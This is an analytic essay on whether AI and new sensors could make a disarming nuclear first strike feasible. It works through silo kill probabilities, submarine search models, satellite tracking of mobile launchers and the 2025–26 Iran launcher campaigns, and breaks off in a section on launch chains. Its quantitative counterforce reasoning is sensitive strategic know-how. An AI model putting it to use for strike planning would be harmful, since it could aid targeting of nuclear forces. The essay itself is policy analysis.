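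The attacker's own losses are another omission. Wirtz observed that the strike would use up nearly the whole American strategic arsenal and might leave the United States behind Britain, France or China. An attacker with several nuclear rivals would have to keep a reserve, leaving fewer warheads to aim at each silo.

*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argues more broadly that technology is eroding states' ability to hide and protect their arsenals. In a summary of a talk on the same work, also titled *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber attributes this to greater accuracy, which has weakened the protection that hardening gives, and better remote sensing, which has weakened concealment.

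The silo formula supports the claim about accuracy. If an attacker halves an aiming error that was equal to the lethal radius, its chance of destroying a silo with one warhead rises from 50 to 94 percent. The claim about concealment is harder to establish, because the share of hidden weapons an attacker could find depends on how well its searchers do against crews trying to evade them. In a reply published in *New Era or New Error?* (Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues, 2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid basis for thinking American submarines were becoming vulnerable. The objection covers only American submarines, but the United States relies on them so heavily that an attacker unable to find them would gain little from perfect accuracy against silos.

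### Wu's model of China, and where to set the threshold

China is a useful test because for decades it relied on a force that many American strategists would have considered too small. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) uses a simplified exchange model to estimate how well China could have retaliated against the Soviet Union in 1984 and against the United States in 2000 and 2010, and finds that retaliation was far from assured in all three cases. Wu concludes that China's own standard for effective deterrence is very low.

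Wu's *Certainty of Uncertainty* describes China's strategy as "first strike uncertainty": denying an attacker confidence that it would destroy all China's nuclear weapons. Wu adds that this uncertainty has to be large enough to deter. In the model's terms, China needed to keep the attacker's chance of facing no arriving warheads low enough, even if the expected number of arriving warheads was not high.

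The two measures can diverge for a small force. Tom Sauer, another letter writer in the exchange that Lantis and colleagues published, put China's arsenal at the time at 80 to 130 weapons, only 30 of which could reach intercontinental range. If an attacker had a 99 percent chance of destroying each of those 30, the expected number surviving would be 0.3, which would suggest a successful disarming strike, but there would still be about a one-in-four chance that at least one missile survived.

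Sauer would set the threshold at that single missile. He argued that one accurate and invulnerable weapon is enough for a second strike, and that being able to retaliate with five, ten or a hundred instead makes no real difference to deterrence. Wirtz, who also thought that a few weapons would deter, cited a 1980s estimate that 100 one-megaton warheads aimed at American cities would promptly kill between 25 and 66 million people. That averages 250,000 to 660,000 deaths per warhead, and the first few would presumably hit the largest cities. An attacker willing to let five warheads through would therefore be accepting well over a million deaths.

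Some planners care about how many warheads arrive even when they do not expect to prevent retaliation. Glaser and Fetter (2016) examine whether the United States should keep and improve its ability to limit the damage that China could do in a nuclear war. Damage limitation has no sharp threshold, since cutting the number of arriving warheads from 40 to 20 would save many lives even if the first strike failed to disarm the defender. The same model can therefore support opposite conclusions, because the strike on the invented defender greatly limits damage but has a 95 percent chance of failing to prevent all retaliation.

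In *Hope Springs Eternal*, Milne (2017) made separate calculations for the United States and China and reached a similarly mixed result. Each could do extraordinary damage to the other, but the United States might still be able to reduce its own risk under certain conditions. Milne notes that official American calculations of this kind are hard to obtain for the years after the early 1960s, and Soviet ones for the whole Cold War. Outsiders therefore have little to check their own models against.

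In the summary of a talk published by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2019), Wu called it highly unlikely that the United States could push China's ability to retaliate below its 2010 level, given China's economic and technical capacity. This was a modest claim, because Wu calculated that China's ability to retaliate in 2010 was far from assured.

China's force has also grown a great deal since then, to 475 launchers for intercontinental missiles by Kristensen and Korda's count. If each held one warhead, an attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher would leave nearly five on average and have less than a 1 percent chance of destroying them all. It would need a chance above 99.9 percent against each launcher to leave an average of only 0.3, as a 99 percent chance would have done against 30 missiles. China probably keeps most of its warheads in storage, so these figures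 apply better to a crisis, when crews would have had time to load them, than to a surprise attack.

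## What would it take to find and destroy submarines at sea?

An attacker needed a nearly 99 percent chance of destroying each of the hypothetical defender's four submarines to be fairly sure of destroying them all. To judge whether any state could come close to that, an analyst can break the job into a chain of tasks, where the submarine survives if the attacker fails at any of them.

| Task | Advance it depends on | What AI could supply |
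|---|---|---|
| Detect a submarine | Sensors with longer range, and better ways to separate a faint signal from noise | Much of the signal processing; better sensors only indirectly, by speeding up research |
| Classify it | Recordings of each type of submarine, and software that can tell them apart | Most of the software, but not the recordings |
| Locate it | Several sensors that share what they hear, or one fast, quiet pursuer | The calculation, but not the speed or quietness |
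| Track it without a break | Quiet vehicles that can stay at sea for months | A pilot for the vehicle, but not its energy |
| Pass the data on | Undersea communication that reaches far without giving away the sender | Shorter messages, but no way round the physics of sound in water |
| Strike every boat at nearly the same time | No new science, but weapons in place and a current position for every boat | Planning and coordination |

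### From a faint sound to a target

Passive sonar picks up the sound of a submarine's machinery and propeller without revealing the listener. Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, so it can find even a silent submarine. But the submarine can hear the pulse from much further away than the searcher can hear the echo, which gives the submarine time to avoid the searcher.

In either case, software has to decide whether the data contain a submarine or only noise. Stefanick (2025) writes in *Undersea nuclear forces* that searching a large area involves thousands or millions of these decisions every hour. If software made a million an hour and wrongly reported a submarine in one of every 10,000, it would raise 100 false alarms an hour. Operators can reduce false alarms by making the software less sensitive, but then it misses more of the faint signals from real submarines. Better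 software improves this trade-off but doesn't remove it. Once false alarms become dense enough, tracking programs lose the real target even with unlimited computing power.

The attacker must also identify what it has found. Finabel (2026), a paper from an organisation of European armies, notes that passive sonar cannot reliably tell a ballistic missile submarine from a non-nuclear one, and that active sonar is usually worse at this. A decoy can exploit this weakness by playing a recording of a submarine.

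Passive sonar gives the direction of a sound but not its distance. A single pursuer can estimate the distance by manoeuvring and comparing directions, but it must move faster than the submarine while staying quiet. Several slower sensors could estimate the distance together, but they would have to communicate, which the submarine might hear.

A submarine's position also goes out of date quickly. A submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 80 square kilometres after half an hour, and about 180,000 square kilometres after a day. Search software can narrow this area by simulating many possible paths and giving more weight to those that fit each new signal. Even so, an attack on eight boats requires eight current positions at the same moment, which is much harder than detecting each boat at some point during a month.

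### How long a search would take

Stefanick describes an example in which ten American attack submarines hunt five missile submarines in 3 million square kilometres of sea, roughly the area he assumes either Russia's or China's submarines patrol. Each hunter detects anything within 10 kilometres and moves at 10 kilometres an hour, so it sweeps 4,800 square kilometres a day. The ten cover the whole area in 63 days.

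If the missile submarines stayed still, the hunters would have found all five by then. A moving submarine can slip into water that the hunters have already searched. The standard formula for a random search of this kind is:

chance of finding one boat = 1 − e^(−time ÷ time needed to sweep the area once)

The hunters need about 180 days to have a 95 percent chance of finding each boat, and even then their chance of finding all five is only 77 percent. After 60 days, their chance of having found all five is about 10 percent, and their chance of having found only one or two is 28 percent.

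By the same formula, doubling the sonar's detection range would raise the chance of finding all five submarines within 60 days from about 10 to 45 percent. A 95 percent chance would require nearly five times the original range.

Most of the assumptions favour the attacker. The hunters know which part of the sea each boat is in, never miss a boat within range, have no false alarms and face no opposition. In reality, the defender would be searching for them too. If the defender's sensors find intruders three times as fast as an intruder finds missile submarines, the defender will find the intruder first three times out of four. The same search would take about ten times as long against the American fleet, whose patrol areas are about ten times as large.

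An attacker could avoid the search by waiting outside a port and following each submarine as it leaves, but the defender knows the route and can check whether anything is behind its boats. The attacker could also attach a beacon to the hull, although Stefanick points out that the defender could detect any signal strong enough for the attacker to detect. Continuous trailing would also tie up many submarines. Using ten attack submarines against Russia and ten against China would take 20 of the 50 that the US Navy had in service in 2022, and a war over Taiwan would create urgent demand for the same boats.

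### How the United States once tracked Soviet submarines

During the Cold War, the United States came close to solving the whole problem by combining several methods. In the late 1960s and 1970s, Soviet submarine missiles had such short ranges that the boats had to sail towards America to use them. As Pimpale recounts, many of them had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the US Navy had installed underwater microphones on the seabed. The system, called SOSUS, relied on a layer of deep water that carries sound for hundreds of miles. It gave only a rough position, so the navy sent aircraft and attack submarines to find and follow the boat.

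By the 1980s, Soviet missiles could reach the United States from waters near the Soviet coast. The Soviet navy kept its missile submarines there, in defended areas called bastions, where the water was too shallow for the deep sound layer. The Americans responded by towing long strings of microphones behind ships and by tapping Soviet undersea communication cables. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, later recalled that his staff could "know exactly where they were", whether the Soviet submarines were in port or at sea.

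This is the best evidence that a state can keep track of another's whole submarine force. But it is testimony from one of the commanders, and nobody tested whether the navy could have sunk every boat before any of them fired.

The bastions made tracking harder, but the loss of the American advantage in quietness did more to end it. Soviet submarines had been so much noisier than American ones that an American pursuer could hear its target without being heard, and move fast enough to work out the distance. As Russian boats became quieter, they became harder to find and follow. In 2021, the head of US Northern Command described a new Russian attack submarine as nearly as quiet as American ones, and US naval intelligence had judged Russia's newest missile submarines to be only slightly noisier than that attack submarine.

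According to Hindustan Times' *America's submarine dominance is under threat*, American submariners used to joke that they could hear Chinese boats from the US west coast, but China is now also developing much quieter ones with Russian technology. The US Navy also has fewer attack submarines to hunt them with than the 96 it had in 1985. Stefanick considers it very unlikely that the United States will regain its old advantage over either country.

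### What AI adds to sonar

In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (*International Security*, 2026), Sanchez examined quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics, and found that only one application, the use of AI to process passive sonar signals, could improve detection. He calls the improvement "evolutionary rather than revolutionary" and considers it highly unlikely that a threat to missile submarines will appear in the coming decades. His conclusion applies to submarine forces that can survive now, and is less reassuring for a state whose submarines are already noisy enough to follow.

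The gain would be modest partly because the way the ocean carries sound varies so much. In parts of the South China Sea, according to Stefanick, background noise differs by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. Off the Chinese island of Hainan, a small change in direction can make a sound 100 to 1,000 times weaker by the time it arrives. Software trained in one place or season may therefore perform badly in another. Published neural networks for sonar also do worse when the signal is faint compared with the noise, and the best results come from combining them with older signal processing and models of ocean physics.

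Training data are another limit, and they favour the defender. A state can record its own waters continuously with fixed sensors and check the results against the known movements of its ships. An attacker has far fewer chances to record a rival's missile submarines, and very few if the boats are as quiet as American ones.

In a 2026 exercise off Hawaii, the US Navy tested an AI sonar system called SensorMAX on two helicopters. According to New Atlas' *US Navy and Lockheed Martin test AI sonar system at RIMPAC 2026*, it processes data from up to eight floating sonar buoys at once, twice as many as older systems, and flags possible threats for the crew. Engineers on the ground can retrain it in under five minutes while the helicopter is still flying. SensorMAX lets the same crew monitor more buoys, but it does not by itself extend each buoy's detection range, which the search calculation showed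 an attacker would need to do.

Sanchez and Stefanick mainly assess technologies that scientists can already describe. Much stronger AI might discover a better sensor, so an analyst has to ask which of the obstacles they identify are physical limits and which are engineering problems that faster research could overcome.

### Sensors that do not listen

Magnetic sensing is the clearest example of an area where a research breakthrough could make submarines easier to find. A submarine's steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field, however slowly and quietly the boat moves. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, suggests that AI might help by finding superconductors that work at higher temperatures. Superconductors make extremely sensitive magnetic sensors but need heavy cooling, so such a material would make the sensors easier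 to deploy in large numbers. Generative AI is showing promise in this search, but the paper notes that researchers have not confirmed any breakthrough.

Range is limited because the magnetic distortion weakens with the cube of distance. Stefanick puts the normal detection range at about 1 kilometre. Pimpale cites a Chinese superconducting detector with a range of 6 kilometres, a distance that requires 216 times the sensitivity needed at 1 kilometre. David Stupples, an electronic engineer at City St George's, University of London, wrote in 2025 that quantum sensors could in theory work at tens of kilometres. A range of 30 kilometres would require 27,000 times the sensitivity needed at 1 kilometre, and the sensor would also have to distinguish the submarine from every other magnetic disturbance it detected.

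Whether a network was practical would depend on the range of its sensors. Continuous coverage of 10 million square kilometres would take more than 3 million sensors with a range of 1 kilometre, at least 88,000 with a range of 6 kilometres, or about 3,500 with a range of 30 kilometres. Easier cooling would make each sensor cheaper, but it would not change the cube law. Stefanick adds that magnetic decoys would easily fool very sensitive detectors.

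Lidar satellites, which measure depth by laser, face different obstacles. Pimpale writes that lidar can reveal submarines within about 200 metres of the surface and that China is trying to reach 500 metres. Stefanick estimates that a satellite would need a laser of about 2 kilowatts, because at 7 kilometres a second it would have to fire about 2,000 pulses a second to land three on a hull 10 metres wide. For comparison, laser weapons start at around 10 kilowatts. AI could conceivably make such satellites affordable, but cloud would still block their lasers, and it covers between half and nearly four-fifths of the Taiwan Strait.

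Pimpale replies that an attacker can choose a clear day. Waiting for one works better against a small force than a large one. If cloud hid each submarine half the time, and the submarines were far enough apart to have unrelated weather, two would both be visible on one day in four, but eight would all be visible on only one day in 256.

Radar can be used to search for a submarine's wake through cloud and at night. American and Soviet scientists studied this method for decades, but Stefanick finds no public evidence that it can reliably track a deep, slow submarine in the open ocean. He quotes a Chinese modelling study which found that the chance of detection falls sharply when the submarine is slow or deep or the wind is high. Pimpale accepts that radar is a greater threat to submarines in shallow bastions than to American submarines in deep water. But the defender can also fly radar over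 its own bastion, and attack submarines hunting there may have to move fast and stay shallow, which makes their wakes easier to detect.

Stupples also proposes using the fibre-optic cables that carry internet traffic as microphones, by measuring how passing sound waves strain the glass. This would provide many more places to listen. But it would still depend on the submarine making enough noise, so quieter submarines would be harder to detect this way, just as they would be with ordinary sonar.

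Pimpale's most speculative option is detecting the neutrinos that a submarine's reactor emits in enormous numbers. Nothing can shield them, but they also pass through almost any detector. He is encouraged by a recent experiment that used a target weighing only 3 kilograms to detect neutrinos from a reactor, and he thinks the method might eventually improve 10,000-fold. Distance would more than cancel that gain. A detector that worked 20 metres from a reactor would receive a signal 25 million times weaker at 100 kilometres, even if the submarine's reactor were just as powerful. Pimpale also mentions quantum effects that might make detectors vastly smaller, but says nobody knows whether they are physically possible.

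The more persuasive proposal is to combine several weak sensors. If two unrelated sensors each raise a false alarm in one of every 1,000 patches of sea, both will raise one in the same patch only once in a million. This is why Stupples expects AI that combines data from many sources to turn minor anomalies into confident detections. But requiring both sensors to agree also means missing more submarines. If each has a 50 percent chance of detecting a real submarine, both will detect it only 25 percent of the time. Better software can improve the balance between false alarms and missed submarines, but only if the sensors fail for different reasons. A submarine that goes deep and slows down reduces its noise, its wake and its visibility to lasers all at once, which could cause different sensors to miss it together.

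### Drones and sensor networks

A network also has to share its data, and water makes that difficult. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026), a report by Bruce Jones and David Victor, argues that physics keeps the seas far from transparent for now. It disputes the idea that AI will link undersea devices into "kill webs", networks that find a target and direct weapons to it, as similar networks do above the surface. According to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Jones and Victor conclude that undersea advantage will depend on stealth rather than connectivity.

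AI could probably supply much of the judgement that an underwater drone needs to follow a submarine without human help, but supplying enough energy is harder. Stefanick describes a Chinese study of a large drone with an improved power system, which could travel 560 kilometres at 19 kilometres an hour or 2,780 kilometres at half that speed. It would run out of energy after about 30 hours at the higher speed or 12 days at the lower one, while a nuclear submarine can patrol for months. Pimpale suggests giving drones small nuclear power sources. Stefanick answers that a reactor-powered drone would need the same quieting as a modern submarine and would cost almost as much.

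Drones could instead follow a submarine in relays, but each would need another close enough to receive its signal. Stefanick assumes a signal range of 10 kilometres, which he considers generous because the signal would be loud enough for the submarine to hear. Covering 10 million square kilometres would take about 100,000 drones, plus many more in transit or under repair. If the signal carried 30 kilometres, about 11,000 would be enough, but the submarine could detect the signal more easily.

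Current programmes are far from such numbers. O'Connor (2026), in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk*, reports that the US Navy's large Orca drone is about five years late and that another, Manta Ray, should be operational in about a decade. Uncrewed surface vessels are further along because they can use radio and ordinary engines. Stupples cites Sea Hunter, an American vessel that has autonomously followed a diesel-electric submarine for extended periods. But Sea Hunter is easy to see and attack, as surface vessels are, and the submarine it followed was not a nuclear-powered missile boat in the open ocean.

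China has the most ambitious network. Graham and Singer, in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, describe its Transparent Ocean strategy as a five-layer system from the seabed to space. Satellites, uncrewed boats, underwater gliders and seabed sensors send data to a central hub. Seabed docking stations would let drones recharge without surfacing, and cables would carry data to shore. Chinese and Russian forces shared tracking data in real time during exercises near Vladivostok in August 2025. Graham and Singer call this an early demonstration of a mature network. Horowitz (2026) was more cautious in testimony to a US congressional commission on China, because little public information about the programme exists.

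Docking stations and cables would solve several of the problems that make drones fail in the open ocean, but only where China can install and protect them. The network therefore threatens American attack submarines near China much more than American missile submarines, which can hide elsewhere. Its main effect may be to protect China's own ability to retaliate, by making it more dangerous for American attack submarines to hunt Chinese missile submarines in the western Pacific.

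Reports about the network often cite a claim that it could reduce an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5 percent. Asia Times takes the figure from Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. They found it in Chinese articles that the state may have approved. Black and Kaushal say this would require many layers of connected active and passive sensors, and probably a lot of data on how the target submarines sound. They found no proof that China had developed and tested the equipment to that extent.

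The 5 percent figure is thus a claim about what a completed network would achieve, not a result from tracking real submarines. It depends on how quiet the simulated submarine was, how large an area the sensors covered and how long the boat stayed there, none of which Asia Times reports. Even if the figure is accurate, it would not be good enough for a disarming strike. An attacker with an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each of eight boats would have only about a two-in-three chance of destroying them all.

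### Why the forecasts differ

Pimpale estimates that a state with a large enough AI lead could build a useful surveillance system in two to four years. Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Pimpale nonetheless partly agrees with Stefanick, accepting that no single technology would be decisive and that better sonar alone would leave submarines safe.

Stefanick and Pimpale differ mainly over who would have the better technology. Stefanick expects both sides to improve at a similar pace, which would favour the defender because sensors and drones are easier to install, power and repair near home. Pimpale says this may well be right if the two sides keep pace, but he is interested in what happens if AI puts one side many years ahead.

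Such a lead would help much more with engineering problems, such as the cost of satellites and the skill of autonomous drones, than with cloud, the cube law or the short range of quiet underwater signals. Pimpale expects mass production to be the greatest uncertainty, because much of the knowledge factories rely on is unwritten and AI would have trouble learning it. His estimate of two to four years therefore looks optimistic even for an attacker with a large lead.

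Missile defences could make up for some of the submarines an attacker missed. Pimpale adds that weapons in orbit might destroy a submarine within minutes of its first launch. He acknowledges that one or two missiles could still escape from each submarine, and each missile may carry several warheads.

The answer also depends on whose submarines the attacker is hunting. Pimpale thinks it is unclear whether American or Chinese submarines would be easier to find, since the American ones are spread across the oceans while the Chinese ones are in a smaller but defended area. For a state with a large AI lead, the Chinese submarines look like the easier target, because there are fewer of them and the search area is about a tenth of the size. The physical limits on detection protect the American submarines best, and these carry a much larger share of their country's warheads.

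## What would it take to find mobile missile launchers?

Mobile launchers are easier to detect than submarines because they travel on roads, and radar satellites can already pick out a moving truck through cloud. Pimpale considers finding them the most achievable of the attacker's technical tasks, and thinks a state could build the necessary satellites today without any lead in AI.

China has particular reason to worry about its mobile launchers being found. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that China should not expect any of its silos to survive a strike by accurate American missiles. Unless China launched its silo missiles before they were hit, its retaliation from land would depend on its truck-mounted missiles.

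### How quickly a sighting goes out of date

A sighting helps the attacker only if it still knows roughly where the launcher is when a weapon lands. Suppose a launcher drives at 40 km/h. Fifteen minutes after its last sighting, it could be anywhere within 10 km, an area of about 314 km². The area grows with the square of the time:

area = π × (speed × time)²

| Minutes since the last sighting | Distance the launcher could have driven | Area it could be in |
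|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 km | 1.4 km² |
| 15 | 10 km | 314 km² |
| 30 | 20 km | 1,257 km² |
| 45 | 30 km | 2,827 km² |

Launchers mostly keep to roads, so the real number of hiding places is smaller than the circle suggests, especially where roads are few.

Three delays add up before a weapon arrives: the time since a satellite last imaged the launcher, the time to analyse the image and pass on the position, and the weapon's flight time. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, put the flight time of a long-range ballistic missile at 20 to 40 minutes. If the last image was taken 15 minutes before the missile is fired and the flight takes 30 minutes, the position is 45 minutes old when the missile arrives, even if the analysis is instant.

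The attacker could fire enough warheads to cover everywhere the launcher might have gone. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this would take up to a dozen warheads for a launcher confined to one road, and at least several dozen for one that can choose between roads or drive off them. At a dozen each, attacking China's 132 mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles would take 1,584 warheads, nearly all of the 1,770 that the United States has on missiles or at operational bases. At three dozen each, it would take more than the whole American stockpile.

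The other option is to send the missile a new position while it is flying. An update a minute before impact would shrink the search area to 1.4 km². The United States has avoided equipping its nuclear missiles to receive such updates because an enemy might interfere with the updates or even divert the warhead. Current warheads also cannot steer once the missile releases them, about ten minutes after launch. The United States developed steerable warheads in the 1970s, but an attacker would have to build and deploy a new force of missiles to use them this way.

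### Keeping watch from orbit

Ordinary cameras are poorly suited to continuous tracking because they need daylight and clear skies. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that land has both for only about 30 percent of hours. They also found that, over a year of weather at two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, a satellite could have photographed all four at once less than 1 percent of the time. An attacker can wait for a clear day, as Pimpale suggests, but it might wait a long time for clear skies over every patrol area in Russia or China at once.

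Radar works at night and through cloud. One mode produces detailed images of the ground, and another detects moving vehicles by the change in frequency of the returning pulse. Lieber and Press argued in 2017 that a moderately sized set of radar satellites could almost continuously watch most of the places where mobile missiles might operate.

Older official estimates were less encouraging. Fetter and Sankaran summarise a 2007 US Congressional Budget Office study of military radar satellites. Its most capable option, with 21 satellites, would cost $33–46 billion to build and about as much again to run for 20 years. The satellites could image a given area 20 to 40 percent of the time, in enough detail to show objects a metre across. Under the most optimistic assumptions, they could watch for fairly fast vehicles 67 percent of the time. Raising image coverage to 75 percent would take 88 satellites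 at about $1 billion each, and a quarter of the launchers would still be out of view at any moment.

Satellites have become far cheaper since then, but the cost of covering a given area has fallen by half at most, before allowing for inflation. The Finnish company ICEYE builds radar satellites for $5–10 million each. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that small satellites like these cover about a hundredth as much ground per orbit as the ones in the 2007 study, so matching one of those would take about a hundred small satellites, at a total cost of $0.5–1 billion. Persistent coverage would take hundreds or thousands of small satellites. AI could make them cheaper to design and build.

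In his 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, Thomas MacDonald tested the idea in more detail by simulating sets of radar satellites and modelling how an attacker's uncertainty about each launcher's location would grow. He found that tracking would need 50 or more satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars. The United States could probably afford that over a couple of decades. The more serious problem is his finding that cheap or already available countermeasures would defeat the system.

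Some of those countermeasures need no equipment. According to Pimpale, a radar satellite currently passes over a given region about every 30 minutes. Crews who know the timetable can park under cover for each pass and drive in between. The Stanton Foundation's *Stanton 2021 Nuclear Security Grant Program*, an example research proposal, states that earlier studies played down gaps of this length, although a launcher could use them to move tens of kilometres unseen. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, a talk at Stanford, MacDonald (2023) argued that researchers had assumed crews would operate their launchers badly, and that simple changes in routine are enough to protect the launchers today.

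Pimpale correctly argues that more satellites would shrink the gaps between passes until hiding from each one became impractical, but brief interruptions still add up. If the attacker has a 95 percent chance of keeping track of a launcher through each 15-minute period, after six hours it would still be following only 29 percent of the launchers it started with. With a 99 percent chance, it would still be following 79 percent. It would have to find the launchers it lost and recognise them among other traffic.

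### Where AI would and would not help

Recognising vehicles is the most obvious job for AI, because people could not look through so many images in time. Accuracy matters as much as speed. In a country with 300,000 heavy trucks, software that misidentified one in 100 as a launcher would produce 3,000 false alarms. An error rate of one in 10,000 would produce only 30, few enough that an attacker could plausibly check them by other means.

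Better recognition helps only if the launcher looks different from other vehicles. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile that would fit in a vehicle outwardly identical to a common articulated lorry. Fetter and Sankaran note that no one could have told it apart from the hundreds of thousands of real lorries on Soviet roads, even in the sharpest satellite image. Software would have needed some other clue, such as radio signals or the behaviour of an escort.

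AI is also likely to help combine such clues. A radar track, a photograph taken an hour earlier and a short radio transmission might each be ambiguous but together point to one truck. AI could also learn crews' habits, such as which tunnels they prefer and how long they stay, and so rule out much of the area where a launcher could be. However, crews may behave differently in a war. Fetter and Sankaran point out that a state may never rehearse its full set of countermeasures in peacetime, so an attacker could not check whether its software would cope with them. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) treats the missiles and the hunt for them as two systems that evolve in response to each other.

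AI can also shorten the delay between image and decision, but not the weapon's flight time. If automatic analysis cut the total delay from 55 minutes to 45, the area to search would fall by a third. The remaining 45 minutes would depend on how many satellites the attacker had and how fast its weapons flew. An attacker without enough satellites, secure links to pass on the data and missiles able to use it would learn only where launchers had been, even with excellent software.

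The United States is already building part of what it would take to find mobile launchers. Pimpale reports that it plans to replace older radar aircraft with satellites that track moving vehicles, with launches starting in 2028. He expects China to do the same on a similar timetable.

### From Iraq in 1991 to Iran in 2026

Air forces have hunted mobile launchers in several wars, usually without much success. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired about 88 modified Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia despite an intense hunt for the launchers, according to the Atlantic Council. Ynetnews reports that Iraqi crews hid the launchers under bridges by day and fired at night, and that even special forces on the ground repeatedly failed to stop the crews. The hunt in the 2003 Iraq war also had limited results.

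Israel had much more success against Iran's mobile launchers in June 2025. FPRI's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025) describes how Israeli forces destroyed early-warning radars in their opening strikes and then held air superiority for 12 days. Within days, Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 launchers. Marine Corps University reports that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu later put the losses at more than half of Iran's launchers. The think tank CEPA calls this arguably the first air campaign to hit mobile launchers successfully at scale.

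The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Iranian missile crews worked from tunnels deep under mountains, and The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran’s ballistic missile crews* (2026) describes them as very safe while they stayed inside. They had to come out to fire, which exposed them to Israeli drones carrying cameras and small missiles. Satellite photographs in To Vima's *Iran’s Underground Missile Cities Have Become One of Its Biggest Vulnerabilities* show launchers that left a base for a nearby canyon and were destroyed before they could fire.

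Progress then slowed. On 12 March, Israeli officials said they had destroyed about two-thirds of Iran's launchers, but that figure had barely changed in a week of intensive strikes, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran’s missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. By early April, American intelligence estimated that nearly half of the launchers were still intact, more than the Israeli figure implied. Some of these were buried and out of reach, according to a CNN report relayed in Business Standard's *Iran has significant missile capability despite US-Israel strikes*.

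*Iran still able to access around 70% of its pre-war missile stocks* (Report, 2026), citing The New York Times, says Iran could use about half of its launchers when a ceasefire began on 8 April. By 19 April it had dug out about 100 more, bringing the usable share to around 60 percent. This is hard to reconcile with another estimate of about half, because one estimate includes buried launchers and the other excludes them. The percentages also depend on how many launchers Iran had before the war. If 100 launchers raised the share by ten percentage points, Iran had about 1,000. The more than 300 that the Israeli air force claims to have destroyed, according to CEPA, would then be less than a third of the total.

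Confirming the damage to the missiles themselves was harder still. 444's *Az USA szerint Irán rakétáinak csak harmadát sikerült biztosan megsemmisíteni* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that after almost a month of bombing the United States could confirm it had destroyed only about a third of Iran's missiles. Another third were probably destroyed or trapped underground.

*Square Peg in a Round Hole*, from the anonymous military newsletter secretaryrofdefenserock, argues that the 2026 campaign repeated the failures of 1991 and of the Allied attacks on German V-weapons in 1943–45. That seems too pessimistic. Destroying half or more of a launcher force would be a large improvement on 1991, and a Pentagon official told Reuters that Iranian missile and drone attacks had fallen by about 90 percent. But a conventional campaign can succeed by reducing the rate of fire, whereas a disarming nuclear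 strike fails if even a few launchers launch their missiles. If an attacker destroyed two-thirds of China's 132 mobile launchers, 44 would survive.

The conditions over Iran were also unusually favourable. The same drone could find a launcher and fire at it, so the launcher's position was perhaps one minute old, rather than 45, when the weapon hit. Russia and China have much stronger air defences, and The Maritime Executive's *Conflict With Iran Opens a Missile Defense Gap for China* argues that China's could prevent this kind of hunt altogether. Russia is about ten times the size of Iran, and China nearly six times. An attacker that first spent days destroying their air defences would give up surprise, and the launchers could fire in the meantime.

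In other respects, Iran was a harder target, because its crews expected an attack and had dispersed. Nuclear warheads would also destroy launchers over a much wider area than a drone's missile, and could block many more tunnel entrances. A launcher trapped in a blocked tunnel cannot retaliate at once, which might be enough for an attacker that planned to finish the war within hours. But Iran recovered about 100 launchers in 11 days, so in a longer war the attacker would have to strike again.

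### Garrisons in peacetime, dispersal in a crisis

A surprise attack would avoid most of the search, because Russian and Chinese launchers would normally be in their garrisons. The attacker would need to check how many were there, but it could target buildings instead of tracking moving vehicles.

The launchers' protection would then depend on how fast they could leave. Suppose the missiles take 30 minutes to arrive, a warning reaches the garrison after four, and the crews need another 15 to get moving. The launchers would have 11 minutes on the road and could be 7 km away, somewhere in an area of about 170 km². If the crews needed half an hour, or if missiles fired from submarines close to the coast arrived in ten minutes, every launcher would still be in the garrison. Satellites that watched garrisons closely could also reveal preparations to leave. Fetter and Sankaran warn that in a crisis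 this could tempt an attacker to strike before the launchers dispersed.

Cheap countermeasures become much more effective once the launchers have dispersed. With three convincing decoys for each real launcher, China's 132 launchers would become 528 targets, and an attacker that could not tell them apart would need four times as many warheads. Jamming need not last long, because if a satellite loses a launcher for 15 minutes, the attacker has to search 314 km² to find it again. But jammers reveal their own positions, so Pimpale expects the defender to need decoy jammers as well.

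Covered roads may be the strongest protection. Pimpale describes tunnels of metal mesh, which radar cannot penetrate, with opaque fabric on top to block cameras. A defender could put them up within weeks or months. The mesh would also block mobile phone and satellite navigation signals. He therefore expects governments to cover a few hundred miles of remote state-owned roads and leave civilian roads uncovered unless a nuclear crisis seemed close.

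Mesh tunnels would hide the launchers but confine them to a known route. If it takes a dozen warheads to cover a launcher that could drive 20 km in either direction along one road, each warhead covers 3 or 4 km. At that rate, about 150 warheads would cover 300 miles of tunnel, however many launchers were inside and whether or not the attacker could see them. The defender would do better to have many more miles of tunnel than it needed, or to keep using ordinary roads as well.

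Success against submarines could make the launchers harder to destroy. Pimpale expects a state that feared for its submarines might start sending its launchers on patrol in peacetime. An attacker that had counted on finding them in their garrisons would then have to track them across the country too.

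## What would it take to stop a launch order or intercept the missiles that survive?

A submarine or launcher the attacker fails to find is dangerous only if its crew receives a valid order and its missiles get past any missile defences. Disrupting the rival's command system would mainly delay retaliation. Interception could in principle stop it, but only if the defences can handle every remaining warhead.

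### Delaying an order and preventing one

A state has to complete a chain of steps to launch its missiles before they are hit. Pimpale lists six, from gathering evidence of an attack to getting the missiles safely away from their launch sites, and all of them must happen within about half an hour. If each step had a 95 percent chance of working in time, all six would work only 74 percent of the time.

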